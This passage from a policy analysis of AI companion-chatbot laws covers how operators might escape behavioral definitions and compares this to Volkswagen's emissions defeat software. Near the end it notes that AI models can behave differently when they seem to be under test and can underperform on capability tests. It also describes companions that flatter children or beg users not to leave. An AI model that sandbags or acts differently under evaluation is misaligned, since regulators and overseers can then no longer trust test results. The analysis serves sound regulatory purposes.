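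The annotators still disagreed on about 6% of annotations after each pair had met to compare notes, so that figure isn't comparable with the agreement between independent judges. Rauh and colleagues also point out that they didn't test the underlying models systematically. One walk-through per app can show that a feature exists but can't establish how often a chatbot says something.

The other tests have the opposite weakness, because they mostly send messages straight to a model, without the saved memories, notifications and design of a finished app. In CoMPASS, for example, the simulated user can write as though a week has passed, but the model still receives one continuous conversation, so this doesn't test an app's memory. Such a test would give Products A and C the same score because they share a model.

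A legal test should examine the finished product, with its real instructions and memory, and measure how often each user encounters the behavior over a fixed period such as a month. A benchmark score for the underlying model could help a regulator decide which products to examine first.

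## How behavioral tests are escaped and how laws respond

A company that knows which behaviors bring its chatbot under a law can change the chatbot so that it no longer meets the definition. Legislators often want this result. If product B, the companion app, stops encouraging children to keep secrets from their parents, its owner has complied with the law, whatever the motive. The change is an escape only if the harm continues in a form the law doesn't cover.

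Similar changes can fall on either side of that line:

| Change | Version that removes the harm | Version that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop unprompted questions about feelings | The chatbot leaves the subject alone | It writes "You seemed sad yesterday", which isn't a question |
| End every session after 30 minutes | The app closes until the next day | A new session opens at once, with the same persona and memory |
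| Add a disclaimer | A user who thought the companion was human learns that it isn't | The companion still begs the user not to leave |
| Divide the product among companies | Each company answers for the part it controls | The company that answers to users has no money and no control over the model |

Courts have had little chance to rule on any of this. Of the 12 state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine start in 2027.

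### Switching off one behavior

When a definition joins its conditions with "and", a company can avoid it by making its product fail just one. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain an ongoing personal dialogue. The operator of product A, the general assistant, could train it never to ask such questions. A would then fall outside the definition, even though it would still remember its users and talk to them about their divorces every night. The operator would lose little, since A asked these questions in only 0.2% of conversations.

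Legislators could replace "and" with "or", or require any two of the three behaviors. The earlier example assumed that 60% of A's users leave its memory on, 5% get unprompted emotional questions and 8% keep up a personal dialogue. If these are unrelated, the share of users with whom A shows enough of the behaviors is:

| Rule | With emotional questions | With the questions switched off |
|---|---|---|
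| All three ("and") | 0.24% | 0% |
| At least two | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Any one ("or") | 65% | 63% |

If the tests are joined by "or", switching off the questions hardly matters, but most users count only because they left the memory on. A coding assistant that remembers a programmer's preferences would then be outside the law only because it isn't "designed to simulate" a relationship. The two-out-of-three rule is a better compromise, because 4.8 million of A's 100 million users still count after the questions are switched off. However, it could also cover an AI diary, which by its nature remembers entries and discusses personal matters.

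S9051B, New York's 2026 law on features unsafe for minors, treats each of its twelve features as a separate violation, so removing one doesn't excuse the others. It covers unprompted "content regarding the user's emotions" as well as questions, so it applies to remarks such as "You seemed sad yesterday".

The drawback is that the law applies to many harmless products. In July, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked the governor to veto the bill because it could cover AI tutors, language apps and research tools. Some of the wording it quoted is not in the enacted text, but the basic definition is still broad enough to cover these products.

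### Restarting the conversation

Companies could also exploit words such as "sustained" and "ongoing". Product B could end every session after 30 minutes and start a new one when the user taps a button, and its owner could argue that no session lasts long enough to count.

This argument is weak against section 1700, which requires a sustained relationship rather than a long session and expressly mentions information from earlier sessions. In California, extra sessions could even help prove that B sustains a relationship "across multiple interactions".

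Restarts are more useful for avoiding duties that depend on how long an interaction lasts, such as New York's requirement to notify users every three hours that a companion isn't human. If someone talks to B from 7 p.m. to 10:30 p.m. in seven sessions, the owner could claim that no interaction reached three hours.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its chatbot rules addresses this by defining a continuous interaction as one that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity". Such an interaction can extend over several threads or chatbot profiles. Under that definition, B would owe the user a reminder by 10 p.m., even if the user had switched to a different character at 9. The definition affects only when reminders are due, not which chatbots the law covers. For adult users, an operator can avoid the timed reminders by keeping the disclosure on screen permanently.

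The draft doesn't set a maximum length for a pause. Someone who returns after ten minutes is presumably still in the same interaction, but someone who returns after two hours may not be. Operators also have to link a person's activity across threads and profiles, which raises a privacy concern they could reduce by storing only the times of messages. That would fit reasonably well with another rule in the draft, which turns off memory of earlier sessions by default for minors but lets operators keep data for as long as a legal or safety duty requires.

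S9051B makes frequent restarts counterproductive because it bars a chatbot from using anything personal that a child said in a previous session. If a chatbot restarted at 7:30, it could no longer use anything personal a child had told it at 7:29.

A limit that really closes the app for the evening gives the user a break, so it doesn't matter if the owner's main aim was to avoid the law.

### Disclaimers

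Adding "I'm an AI, not a real person" to every conversation is easy, and it helps anyone who had been misled. It does much less for people who already know they are talking to software. Members of the Reddit community on AI relationships, for example, write instructions for their own companions, so they hardly need to be told.

A disclaimer can satisfy a duty to give notice, but it shouldn't take a product outside section 1700, since none of the three behaviors depends on what the user believes. It also doesn't excuse flattery or emotional appeals under S9051B, which lists deception separately. Even for deception, the text from the New York State Senate sets a demanding standard, which is whether an output has the capacity or tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". Small print that a 17-year-old would understand may therefore not be enough for an 8-year-old.

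Colorado's draft tries to prevent disclaimers that users don't notice. A permanent disclaimer must stay visible without scrolling or clicking, in a font at least as large as any other text on the interface. On a device without a screen, a disclaimer for minors must play louder than the conversation, and the operator must repeat it at reasonable intervals. In judging whether the intervals are reasonable, the department would consider whether the operator had tested that users understood they were talking to an AI.

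A large permanent banner takes up space on a phone, and people may stop noticing it, so the draft sensibly doesn't rely on disclosure alone. It also covers whether operators have tested their safeguards against a chatbot that expresses loneliness, guilt or distress to keep a child talking.

### Dividing the product among companies

One company could supply a model, a second could sell a persona called Daniel as a text file, and a third could run a plain chat app where users paste the file. The first would say it sells a general model, the second that it only wrote some text, and the third that it never designed a companion.

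State laws usually make the app company the operator. Under section 1700, the company could still argue about the words "designed to". S9051B largely removes this argument because its basic definition doesn't depend on what a company intended to build.

Enforcement is harder when the operator has no assets. The owner of product B might move the app into a subsidiary with $1,000 in the bank while a parent company collects the subscriptions. New York could then win a $25,000 penalty and recover almost none of it. S9051B has three provisions that help:

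- The definition of an operator includes a company's affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners if they provide the chatbot to a user.
- A court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and their structure would otherwise prevent the state from recovering what it is owed.
- A contract can't shift liability onto people in exchange for access to an operator's products. A platform with a persona gallery, for example, couldn't make the personas' authors agree to pay its fines.

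The joint liability rule requires the attorney general to prove purpose, which brings back some of the difficulty of proving intent. It also applies only to affiliated companies, so it wouldn't cover the three independent businesses behind Daniel.

Colorado's law may reach companies further up the supply chain. According to the Colorado General Assembly, it applies both to companies that develop a service and make it publicly available and to those that offer one to consumers. Under the August draft, "makes publicly available" includes selling or licensing a service to a third party. A supplier that licensed a finished chatbot to a dating company could therefore have duties alongside the dating company.

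That would give the supplier a reason to check what its customers do. But a supplier with 10,000 customers can't easily read every persona prompt, and might turn small businesses away instead.

A lighter option is to require companies to share information. Colorado's draft already does this for automated decisions about matters such as housing. A company that builds another firm's system into its own product must get the developer's documentation and pass it on to its customers. A similar rule for chatbots would at least give the dating company whatever documentation the supplier had to produce about its safety tests.

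### New features and foreign services

Designers can also invent features that aren't on a legislature's list. An app could show a plant that wilts while the user is away, which would pressure a child to return without any message from the chatbot.

S9051B lets the attorney general add features by regulation if they simulate companionship or a relationship, or are deceptive to minors. The plant might qualify if the app presented it as something the user and the companion were growing together. A regulation is usually quicker to make than a new law, but it gives companies less certainty about what they may build, and they could challenge a regulation that exceeded what legislators had authorized. This power may not cover features that are only habit-forming. Colorado's draft deals with some of these separately by including login streaks and badges among the rewards that operators may not give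 minors at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement.

CCIA warned that a strict law could push minors toward AI companions run from abroad or sold on a gray market. S9051B applies to conduct that occurs even partly in New York, and the attorney general can sue companies outside the state, but collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States is much harder. The risk is real, but CCIA didn't estimate how many minors would switch, and the same objection applies to almost any rule for online services.

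### Volkswagen's emissions software

Some products behave differently when they are being tested. The best-documented precedent is Volkswagen's evasion of US emissions tests. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where cars followed a fixed driving cycle on rollers. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and turned on the full emission controls only then. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with this software, from model years 2009 to 2016.

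Road tests exposed the gap between emissions in the laboratory and in actual driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired a West Virginia University team to measure emissions from three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, using portable instruments on five routes in California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both met it in the laboratory. The third car met the standard on the road except in hilly rural driving, so the standard was achievable in most real conditions.

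In September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told car manufacturers to expect extra tests under normal driving conditions on top of the standard cycles (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The Associated Press described this as a sweeping change that would add testing on the road (Daly and Krisher, 2015).

The legal power was not new, however. EPA (2013) shows that manufacturers under investigation had to prove that their designs didn't unnecessarily weaken emission controls in normal use. That burden of proof had little effect until someone measured the cars' emissions outside the laboratory.

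The European Union introduced its own tests under real driving conditions in 2017. An ICCT analysis of diesel cars made before then found suspicious levels of nitrogen oxides in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set the thresholds for "suspicious" itself, so the results don't prove that every such car had prohibited software, but they suggest the problem went well beyond one company.

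An AI model can also behave differently when it appears to be in a test or when a task is framed differently, even if nobody programmed it to. Laboratory tests of a chatbot could therefore be misleading even if its operator is honest.

### Checks on real use and the burden of proof

The equivalent of a road test for a chatbot is to test the product that customers use. A regulator could open ordinary accounts without telling the operator, use them for a month and compare the results with the operator's laboratory tests. This takes time and produces few conversations, but it doesn't require anyone to read real users' messages.

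Colorado's draft leaves more of the work to operators. To judge whether a company took reasonable measures to protect minors, the department would consider whether the company had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios, whether they still worked after updates, and whether the company monitored the service and acted on user reports. The law also requires an annual report, and the Colorado Attorney General can ask that it include additional figures on how well safeguards work, which could include rates from real conversations.

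New York's attorney general must run a website where the public can report violations of S9051B. Complaints are evidence that is easy to gather, but children who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to file them.

A gap between the laboratory and real use doesn't prove cheating. If product A flattered users in 0.1% of test conversations and 1.5% of real ones, the real rate would be 15 times as high, the same as the lower figure for the worst car's nitrogen oxide emissions. But A's real users might be lonelier than the simulated ones, so the regulator should first compare conversations of the same type. Flattery is also much harder to measure than nitrogen oxides.

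The EPA's current rule suggests a way to assign the burden of proof. For tests at intermediate temperatures, EPA's *Prohibition of defeat devices* has three levels:

- If carbon monoxide exceeds a certain limit, the EPA automatically treats the car as having a prohibited device.
- If certain other pollutants exceed theirs, it presumes the same unless the manufacturer provides evidence of another cause.
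- In less serious cases it may investigate, and the manufacturer has to show that the design is acceptable. On request, it must also explain how its software works both during and outside the official tests.

A chatbot law could copy the second level. If a regulator found a much higher rate in real use than in the operator's own tests, the operator would have to explain the difference. Requiring every operator to prove its chatbot harmless from the start would be much harsher, because a small business like B's owner can't prove that a downloaded model will never write something harmful. S9051B already places one burden on operators through its age check.

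Crenshaw recommends that Colorado give companies notice and a chance to fix a problem, and penalize systemic or uncorrected failures rather than isolated errors. That would be fair to a company whose update accidentally made its chatbot more flattering, but a company that evaded the rules on purpose could profit until someone noticed. Legislators could limit the chance to fix problems to unintentional violations. New York lets the attorney general recover the profits from a violation, which reduces the reward for delay.

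General consumer law still applies when a company escapes a definition. According to the Associated Press, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT broke their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. These claims don't depend on whether ChatGPT legally counts as a companion, so OpenAI couldn't defeat them by removing one behavior that a statute lists. But such claims usually come after the harm, and broad laws give companies less guidance about what to change.

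### How companies can game compute and capability tests

Other definitions can also be gamed. A developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold, or leave an experimental run out of its total. It can also distill a stronger model into a small one. Under a capability definition, it can make little effort to elicit the capability, or avoid testing so that a bad result isn't "reasonably foreseeable". Perplexity scores can be manipulated too.

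A company can get under a compute threshold without making its system less dangerous, because computation itself isn't the harm. By contrast, if a company stops its chatbot from flattering children both in tests and in real use, the children benefit even if the company only wanted to avoid a fine. Behavioral definitions have less of this advantage when they rely on behaviors such as memory, which are signs of a relationship rather than harms.

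Compute is better protected than capability against the kind of cheating Volkswagen practiced, in which a product behaves differently during a test. A developer can misreport how much compute it used for training, but the model's behavior during a test can't change that amount. A model can, however, appear incapable by underperforming on a capability test. Legislators who reject behavioral definitions because models can behave differently when tested should therefore have the same doubt about capability definitions.
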